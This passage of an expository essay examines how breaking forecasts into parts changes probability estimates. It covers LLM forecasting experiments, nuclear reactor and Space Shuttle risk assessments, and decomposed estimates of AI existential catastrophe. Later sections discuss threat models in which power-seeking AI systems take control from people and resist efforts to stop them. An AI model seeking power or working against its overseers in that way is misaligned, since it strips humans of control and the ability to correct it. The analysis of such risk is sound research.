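People usually judge an event more probable when the possibilities it includes are spelled out, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the listed ones more vivid. Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. Some students estimated the chance that a death was due to natural causes, and their average was 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 percent.

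The effect depends on which examples are listed, and Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unlikely ones can lower the estimate. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease.

Errors compound across a list of routes to an event as they do along a chain of steps, but they push the total up instead of down. If an accident can happen in any of six independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance, its total probability is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. Someone who judges each at 10 percent gets 47 percent. So the same person could arrive at a low probability of AI catastrophe by listing everything that has to go wrong, and at a high one by listing everything that has to go right to prevent it. Both lists would give the same answer if the numbers were consistent, so trying both is a quick way to check whether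 the layout is affecting the estimate.

### Tests on language models

Language models have made larger experiments practical, because one model can forecast hundreds of questions by several methods. The results are mostly encouraging for decomposition, but they depend heavily on how the model gets its numbers and whether it does the arithmetic itself.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested a method called AuditForecast, which resembles Edwards's system. The model first looks for a way to calculate a starting probability. To forecast whether a share price will end the week above some level, it might use the current price and how much the price usually moves. It then searches for relevant facts that the calculation leaves out, discards those that overlap, and assigns each remaining fact a number by which to multiply the odds. The final probability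 follows by arithmetic. In the comparison method, the model searches the web, discusses the evidence in prose and states a probability.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the test covered 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on events, and from a collection called FutureX. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Source of questions | Free-form reasoning | AuditForecast | Market prices |
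|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | not given |

AuditForecast also beat free-form reasoning with two other models on all three sources. The FutureX gain with GPT-5.4 is less reliable than it looks. More than half of it comes from an easier group of about a tenth of the questions, on which free-form GPT-5.4 scored 0.288, much worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's 0.097.

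Many of the questions had price data from which to set a starting probability, and on these the starting probability accounted for most of the accuracy. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether some value would cross a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the judged multipliers improved the score only to 0.0938. On Polymarket's sports questions, AuditForecast barely beat free-form reasoning (0.2517 against 0.2538). It had a clear lead on Kalshi's entertainment questions, however, so financial data can't explain all of its advantage.

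The overall comparison changes the model's research, its starting point and its arithmetic all at once. To isolate the rule for combining the parts, Cao and colleagues ran a smaller test on 37 Polymarket events:

| How GPT-5.4 reached the final probability | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Starting probability only | 0.0802 |
| Model weighs the additional facts in prose | 0.0815 |
| Program adds or subtracts percentage points for each fact | 0.0807 |
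| Program multiplies the odds for each fact | 0.0764 |

Weighing the facts in prose did slightly worse than ignoring them, and multiplying the odds did best. This fits Edwards's idea that the errors come from combining the facts. But 37 events are very few for judging such small differences. If a forecaster moves from 60 to 75 percent on one event that then happens, the average score over 37 events improves by 0.0026. Two such changes would account for the whole gap between weighing the facts in prose and multiplying the odds.

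Cao and colleagues also had another model judge, with hindsight, the multipliers that GPT-5.4 had assigned in questions about share prices. It rated 73 percent of them as in the right direction and 66 percent as about the right size. Those of the wrong size were much more often too large than too small, whereas Edwards found that people tend to adjust their estimates too little.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more strictly separates judging evidence from combining it. A model read each piece of evidence without seeing the others and rated how strongly it supported each possible answer. A program converted these ratings into likelihoods and combined them with a prior using Bayes' rule. For comparison, the same model was given all the evidence at once and asked for a forecast.

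LEAP had better Brier scores with three of the five models tested. The largest improvement was from 0.297 to 0.192, with Grok-4.20-Fast. It was practically tied with one model and slightly worse with another. Chen and colleagues then took the method apart on a subset of the tasks:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model reads everything at once | 0.269 |
| Model reads everything at once and also gets LEAP's prior | 0.251 |
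| Linear opinion pool (an average of probabilities) | 0.239 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping evidence from the same source | 0.230 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 |

This result is better evidence for mechanical combination than the 37 events are, because the improvement is larger and every method was given the same evidence. Without a sensible prior, however, LEAP did worse than reading all the evidence at once, and counting repeated reports as independent reduced its advantage by more than a third. The prior came from historical data where these existed, and otherwise from the model's background knowledge or a neutral default. The collection also included questions whose answers were already on the web, so some of the tasks were not forecasts.

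Telling a model to reason this way can make its forecasts worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of instructions on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. An instruction to start from a prior and update it added 0.030 to Brier scores that averaged around 0.21. It also moved forecasts further from 50 percent, to an average distance of 20 points, compared with 13 for a plain request.

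Another instruction, written by experienced human forecasters, added 0.023. It asked for the odds of the event given each of two or three related statements, and then for an overall judgment. It did not ask how likely the statements were, or how likely the event was if they were false, and a weighted average needs both. Instructions to break the event down or to make a Fermi estimate had no significant effect. Prompts that mentioned how often similar events had happened helped slightly in one of the two analyses.

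These 2024 models worked without web searches and had to do the judging and the arithmetic in a single answer. AuditForecast and LEAP used newer models and left the final calculation to a program, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. Giving the arithmetic to a program doesn't always help. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič described earlier, small language models estimated quantities much less accurately when a calculator multiplied their factors.

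Sub-questions may help even if nobody combines the answers arithmetically. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions, then researched and forecast each sub-question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the results along with the original research and used its overall judgment to give a final probability. Its Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them (lower is better). The version with sub-questions did better in 94.4 percent of random resamplings of the data, just short of the usual 95 percent standard.

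The whole improvement came from calibration. Bosse and colleagues divided the Brier score into a calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, and a measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, which got slightly worse. The forecasts that used sub-questions also drew on more research, some of it two days more recent, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting the question was what helped. A fair comparison would give the other forecasts the same extra effort.

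All of these methods require someone or something to choose the parts, and models may not be good at that. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the sub-questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. They then generated many forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 other events and checked where the forecasts actually disagreed. The predicted sub-questions matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. For the basketball games, the models had read the same scouting reports that their forecasts later used, so missing information can't explain the failure. A breakdown written before any forecasting may therefore leave out the questions that most affect the answer. Comparing many forecasts finds more of these questions, but it can't reveal one that every forecast gets wrong in the same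 way.

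## The record of decomposed risk estimates for reactors and spacecraft

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how likely an accident is from the ways a system's parts can fail, and usually also how much harm the accident would do. They have made such estimates for some kinds of disaster before any had happened. In nuclear power and spaceflight, accidents followed, so the estimates can be compared with what happened.

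### From a broken pipe to a melted core

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the core can melt if cooling fails. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400, was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment on this problem. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors in the United States.)

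The analyst starts by listing *initiating events*, such as a large break in a cooling pipe. An *event tree* runs forward in time from the break and splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. A *fault tree* runs backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. It stops at parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves.

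This example simplifies the study's illustration, and most of the numbers are invented. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Emergency pumps then have to start, and they need electricity.

The fault tree for the electricity has two levels. The main supply fails only if the grid (probability 0.02) and the backup diesel generators (0.05) both fail, so the analyst multiplies and gets 0.001. The control circuits that switch the supply on also fail with a probability of 0.001. Either failure is enough to stop the pumps, so the analyst adds the two and gets about 0.002. If the power works, the pumps themselves fail with a probability of 0.01. The event tree then has three paths:

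| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power works, pumps work | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 | Safe |
| Power works, pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | about 1 in 100,000 | Melts |
| Power fails | 0.001 × 0.002 | 1 in 500,000 | Melts |

The last path has no branch for the pumps, because they can't run without power. Adding the probabilities of the two paths that end in a melted core gives about 1 in 83,000 per reactor-year. A real assessment does this for thousands of paths and many initiating events.

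The multiplication is correct only if each probability accounts for the earlier failures. Suppose that one pipe break in 100 results from an earthquake that also knocks out the grid and the generators. The chance of losing power after a break is then about 0.012 instead of 0.002, and the total rises to about 1 in 46,000. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A third source of power would help little if the earthquake destroyed that too.

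### The 1975 estimate

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Reactor Safety Study, which began in 1972. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the agency that commissioned it, was persuaded by Rasmussen's plan but wondered whether they dared to try it yet. The study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. US commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted down.

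Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and thought the true figure could be up to five times higher or lower. They expected most such accidents to kill few people or none. For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor strike killing that many.

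The team knew that the method could mislead. Earlier estimates of this kind had put failure rates so low that the figures contradicted ordinary experience, largely because they treated failures as independent, so the team searched for shared causes. The team also acknowledged that nobody could prove they had found every important path to an accident, and that two competent analysts would probably draw different trees for the same system.

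### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group of seven, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method and called the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its figure for core melts was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was greater than a factor of five. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though no one could measure whether they were, and Lewis said that was exactly right.

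Their clearest example is the control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three rods, the probability is one in a million. That is a million times as high, although each rod still fails at the same rate.

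The team dealt with this by taking the geometric mean of the two figures, which was one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's procedure "boggles the mind", and they preferred an estimate from operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found one reactor, in Germany, whose shutdown system would not have worked. If such a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the system is unavailable about 6 of every 100,000 times a reactor needs it. That was four to five times the study's figure for the whole shutdown system. A single faulty reactor is thin evidence, but it suggests a much smaller error than the reasoning about three rods might.

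In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled safety systems that should have been independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final version and put the chance that it would have melted the core at 1 in 300. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and part of the calculation treated the time of failure as random, with that figure as its average. This implied a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. But the valves failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues point out that by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on one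 tank of gas has roughly one chance in seven of going 500 on the next.

Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous. It gave little credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry, and it used cautious assumptions borrowed from safety regulation. The reviewers could not say whether these errors were larger than the ones that made reactors look safer. They also disagreed about whether the method could estimate the total risk with enough confidence to be useful. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already established.

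The NRC accepted the criticism. In a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the agency said it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for overall risk. Others defended the figure. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's results were probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. The company was not neutral, since it had helped with the original study, but it still concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

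The trees were more useful for ranking dangers. They had shown that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, a routine disturbance shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

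The reviewers had also listed known events that could disable several systems at once, including earthquakes and tsunamis. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. In the example above, the analyst handled this kind of failure by multiplying 0.02 by 0.05, because two separate sources of power would both have to fail.

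The NRC kept using the method. It published a draft update in 1989 covering five plants and asked for a peer review, as the NRC explains in the resulting report. In its current description of the method, the NRC says it combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgment.

### Counting meltdowns

By 2012 the world's reactors had run long enough for a rough comparison with the 1975 estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where the three damaged reactors can be counted as one case or three.

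| Count | Rate over 15,000 reactor-years | Rate over 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Five damaged cores | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Estimate from 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The observed rate is 4 to 10 times the estimate. Counting all five damaged reactors gives the right average rate per reactor, but counting three accidents is better for judging how surprising the record is, because one tsunami caused all the damage at Fukushima. If the 1975 estimate were correct for every reactor, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be between 1 and 4 percent. If the rate were instead 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the team's range, three accidents would not be surprising.

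But Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two rises to between 9 and 17 percent. American commercial plants of the type the team studied have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. The 1975 figure implies about a 20 percent chance of at least one meltdown over that period, so the American record is consistent with it.

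The measured rate also depends on the date of the count. The United States had about 400 reactor-years of relevant experience at the time of the Three Mile Island meltdown, so a count made that week would have given a rate 50 times the estimate. A count today gives a rate at most about five times the estimate. Counting right after an accident exaggerates the rate, but counting over decades combines the plants of 1975 with ones that engineers have since improved, often because of earlier accidents. Sources also disagree about what counts as an accident. The 2012 paper lists partial meltdowns among its "incidents" instead, and including them would raise the rate.

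The 1975 figure was probably too low for the world's reactors and may have been about right for American ones. That is a respectable result for an estimate made before any comparable accident. The record also supports Lewis's main complaint, because its range of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 falls at or beyond the edge of what the team thought reasonable.

### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at about 1 in 100,000. He notes that management's figure implies NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

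The managers argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success had to be very close to 1. They had not calculated their figure by multiplying the failure rates of parts. A safety officer instead looked at the record of solid-fuel rockets, the kind that boosted the shuttle off the pad. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for the early failures of new designs and for extra care with the shuttle's rockets, Feynman thought a rate slightly better than 1 in 100 might be achievable, but probably not 1 in 1,000.

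This argument depends on only one part of the system. If the loss of a booster destroys the shuttle, the shuttle can't be safer than its boosters, however reliable everything else is. A failed joint in a booster destroyed Challenger. Decomposition showed that the managers' figure was too optimistic, but it relied on a part with a long record of its own. For the main engines, which had a shorter record, engineers at the manufacturer estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 per flight, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300.

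Decomposed risk estimates can also be too pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) recount that NASA's early risk assessments, from the Apollo era, put the chance of mission success so low that the agency turned away from the method. Apollo crews then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. NASA began using probabilistic risk assessment much more widely after the Challenger accident.

The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing at launch. A NASA official gave the record as two losses in 113 flights in *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk* (2004), and by the program's end in 2011 it was two in 135, or 1 in 68. That is enough to test some estimates:

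| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

The record is consistent with the engineers' figure but not the managers'. It doesn't narrow the risk much further. If the risk had been the same on every flight, two losses would be compatible with any risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 per flight.

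For *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), NASA analysts used their latest model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the shuttle's risk at earlier points in the program. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 at the end. They found that the risk fell in steps rather than steadily, and sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

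If 1 in 10 is right, even the engineers had been far too optimistic about the early flights, and NASA had only about an 8 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without a loss. But the analysts made this estimate with hindsight, using a model that included the dangers the Challenger and Columbia accidents had revealed. A model limited to the dangers people recognized in 1981 would have given a lower figure. The difference between the two figures is the part of the risk that a list of known failures leaves out, like the missing branches that people overlooked in the experiment on cars that won't start.

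A good record would have been weaker evidence than the accidents were. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the shuttle had a 79 percent chance of completing those 24 flights safely, so the managers' perfect record was little evidence that the risk was lower. Confirming a very low figure takes far longer. To be 95 percent confident that meltdowns happen less than once per 100,000 reactor-years, regulators would need about 300,000 reactor-years without one, which would take nearly 700 years with about 440 reactors running.

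### Records for the parts

Neither the reactors nor the shuttle had a record as whole systems when engineers first estimated their risk, but many of their parts did. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves from nuclear plants and other industries. They could also check some intermediate results against records of how often whole safety systems had failed, and the NRC study reports that the calculated figures matched those records closely. Someone who multiplies three judged probabilities to estimate the risk from AI can't check the intermediate results this way.

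Rasmussen's team used judgment where data ran out, and Lewis and colleagues thought this was reasonable for people who knew the equipment well. They compared such judgment to betting on horse races, where the final odds closely match the results over many races. They were more worried about judgments of things nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's main steel vessel bursting. For cases where data are scarce and the theory is very uncertain, they recommended giving upper and lower bounds instead of a single number, and showing how much the final answer depends on those bounds.

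The team gave no number for the risk of sabotage. Many people had asked them to include it, but they could find no convincing way to estimate how likely anyone was to attempt it. A pump's past failures are a fair guide to its future ones, but a saboteur looks for the weakest point in a plant, and past sabotage is not a fair guide to future attempts.

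## How estimates of AI catastrophe are built from parts

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts advanced AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to stop it, which makes it more like the saboteur whom Rasmussen's team left out than like a faulty pump. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, still estimated the probability of such a disaster by judging the probability of each of six steps and multiplying them.

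### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He considers one route, in which AI systems take power from people in ways nobody intended. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for them.

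| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
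| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. For the second, he allowed a 20 percent chance that people would rely on collections of specialized systems that don't plan. He found the third hardest to judge. He expected that giving a system exactly the right goals would be very difficult, but he also thought that a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and that developers would watch for deception.

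On the fourth step, he expected smaller failures to give people some warning, but doubted that every developer would be careful. His estimate for the fifth is well below certainty because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human control. He had not thought much about the sixth.

Multiplying the probabilities is mechanical combination, but every input is a judgment, and there are no outcome data for the overall estimate or for any of the steps. Carlsmith himself calls the numbers unstable and says the premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market. He gives numbers mainly because they make it easier to disagree productively than a phrase like "significant risk" does. That supports stating a probability, but it doesn't justify calculating one by multiplication.

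Small changes in the inputs change the product a lot. Lowering every probability by 10 points would make the product 1.6 percent, and raising every one by 10 points, with the last capped at 100, would make it nearly 13 percent. Few people could justify answering 40 percent rather than 50 on a question like the third.

The product is also a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because it could happen without one of the steps. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also restated the argument with fewer steps, in case using six had lowered the estimate. The shorter version also gives about 5 percent, but he chose his numbers to be consistent across versions, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

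In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total. Faster AI progress can't account for all of the change, because even if the first two steps were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to 9.9 percent. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about routes to catastrophe outside the six steps.

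Events since 2021 have affected the first step most. Anyone who now treats it as certain gets 7.9 percent by multiplying the remaining five numbers. But those numbers cover every arrival date up to 2070, including late ones that would leave little time for a disaster before the deadline. An early arrival leaves more time for a disaster and less time to prepare, so those numbers would probably need to go up too.

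### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the paper and fill in their own numbers. Twelve did so at least in part, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. Most seem to have multiplied their probabilities for the individual steps, but one reviewer whose six numbers multiply to 44 percent gave an overall estimate of 65 percent.

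Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, then put the same questions to superforecasters, people with exceptional records on shorter-term forecasts. Twenty-one of them answered alone in September 2022. They and others later discussed the questions as a team and made final forecasts in May 2023. The two right-hand columns give medians:

| | Original paper | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
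|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the six figures above** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate** | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

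This seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing a decomposed estimate with a whole one on this question. The overall estimate was a third of the product in 2022 and about five times the product in 2023, so the results don't show that multiplying consistently pushes the answer down.

Medians can produce gaps like these even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people give probabilities for two steps. One says 10 and 90 percent, another says 90 and 10, and the third says 50 and 50. The median for each step is 50 percent, so the medians multiply to 25 percent. But the three people's products are 9, 9 and 25 percent, and the median of those is 9 percent.

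It is more useful to compare each person's overall estimate with the product of that person's steps. In the 2022 answers, at least 12 of the 21 match apart from rounding, so those forecasters probably multiplied and didn't judge the whole separately. Four gave a clearly different figure:

| Product of the forecaster's own steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
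| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four people gave a higher estimate when judging the whole than their estimates for the steps implied, two of them by a huge factor. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that bypass the six steps, or they may have misjudged a step or misread a question. Four people are too few to show a general tendency. A better test would randomly assign some forecasters to judge only the steps and others only the whole. It would measure how much the two methods' estimates differ, but not which method is more accurate.

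The steps show where people disagree. Carlsmith's numbers for the first four steps multiply to 13.5 percent, close to the 10.4 percent from the superforecasters' 2023 medians. For the last two steps together, he has 38 percent and they have 2 percent. Part of that gap comes from the sixth step, which is as much about what makes a future valuable as about what will happen, so two people could agree on every event and still answer it differently.

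Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that the systems in step 1 would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance that "artificial general intelligence" would exist by then. The two answers can be consistent because the definitions differ, but the gap is large for two descriptions of roughly the same milestone. They also gave a 6 percent chance that losing control of artificial general intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if it exists by 2070. Multiplying this by 40 percent gives 2.4 percent, compared with their 1 percent estimate for 2070. The extra 130 years could explain the difference.

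### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was one of the 12 reviewers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that the argument's structure largely determined the answer, through the multiple-stage fallacy described earlier. If someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain assigns every step a probability near 50 percent, the answer is about 1.6 percent with six steps and 12.5 percent with three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is between the two.

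Soares gave the three steps of the shorter version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He then quickly filled in the six-step version and got 69 percent, which he took as a sign that the longer list had affected him too. This result is weak evidence, since he was expecting a drop and both sets of numbers were rough.

He argues that estimating the chance that things go well doesn't remove the bias if the estimate uses the same six steps to catastrophe. Humanity survives if any one of them fails, so giving each step a 50 percent chance still implies a 63 in 64 chance of survival. He suggests also listing what survival requires, for example at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have illustrative chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the probability of survival is only 22.5 percent. The hard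 part is to reconcile that with the low probability of catastrophe from the first list.

In his replies, printed with the comments, Carlsmith accepted some of this. He found the suggestion helpful but pointed out that the three conditions aren't strictly necessary, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also argued that some claims do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how much it requires.

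The reviewers' answers count against the strong version of Soares's objection, which is that the six-step layout forces a low estimate. Using the same six steps, one reviewer got 30 percent and another got 44 percent. The layout could still lower everyone's answer somewhat.

Carlsmith said he was considering raising his probability for the fifth step, because a world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage may be one in which it can go on to take over. Raising it from 40 to 60 percent would make the total 7.7 percent. Forecasters can make this kind of correction without outcome data, by thinking more carefully about what the earlier steps would imply, but without that data they can't tell when they have corrected enough.

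### "Dissolving" AI risk

All these calculations use one number for each step, even though the numbers are very uncertain. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist using the pseudonym Froolow, argues that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than the usual estimates suggest.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone would eventually invent advanced AI, and set no deadline. The survey also asked for the overall probability directly:

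| | Direct estimate | Product of the average answers for each step |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| 14 self-described experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

In what looks like a second comparison of decomposed and whole estimates, the direct estimates are about a quarter to a third higher, but averaging each step across respondents before multiplying can create such a gap by itself. If a pessimist gives each of two steps a 90 percent probability and an optimist gives each 10 percent, their own products are 81 and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. Their average answer for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying those averages gives only 25 percent. The direct estimates would therefore look higher even if each person's direct estimate matched their own product.

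Froolow's main calculation doesn't use averages. It picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplies them. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. With the pessimist and the optimist, there are four equally likely results:

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

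Three of the four results are below 10 percent, even though the average is 25 percent. One low number is enough to make a product small, however high the others are. In the full survey, about half of the simulated results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 were 50 percent or higher. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent. That figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down much further than they would an ordinary average.

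The ordinary average is the right choice for someone who wants a single probability. If there were 100 planets, 25 for each row of the table, about 20 catastrophes would happen on the first row's planets, four or five on those in the middle two rows combined, and perhaps none on the last row's, for a total of about 25. A forecaster who gave every planet the median of 9 percent would expect only nine catastrophes.

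Froolow's procedure also combines different people's answers to different steps. Neither the pessimist nor the optimist believes the combinations in the middle two rows, but those rows make up half of the simulation. With only the first and last rows, the average rises from 25 to 41 percent. Froolow acknowledges that the method fails when answers to different steps are correlated. They probably are, since someone who expects AI developers to be careless has reason to worry about several steps.

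Froolow ran some checks on the method. When the inputs varied by no more than 1 percent around Carlsmith's numbers, it reproduced his result almost exactly. Merging some of the steps made very low results less common but barely changed the headline figure. These checks show that the arithmetic works as intended, but not whether the respondents were right.

The essay is more convincing on what to investigate. Research on a step is most valuable when the uncertainty about it is large. In the two-step example, learning that the first step's true probability is 10 percent would lower the overall risk from 25 to 5 percent, and learning that it is 90 percent would raise the risk to 45 percent. Froolow singles out the question of whether people could stop a misbehaving system before it took over. The self-described experts put the chance of failing to stop it at 76 percent, and the whole group put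 it at 57 percent. This gap accounts for more than half of the difference between the products of their step probabilities.

### The Analytica model

In 2023, a group working on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project used the program Analytica to build an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains how the model works and responds to Froolow.

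Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps or select any of the reviewers' answers. The model can replace each single number with a distribution whose width reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. It then draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the six values, and repeats this thousands of times. The distributions describe a spread of opinion, so they would get narrower if the reviewers came to agree, whether or not they were right.

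The model reproduces Froolow's effect. Starting from Carlsmith's numbers, the median result falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent as the distributions get wider, while the average hardly moves. The article explains this with the formula

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

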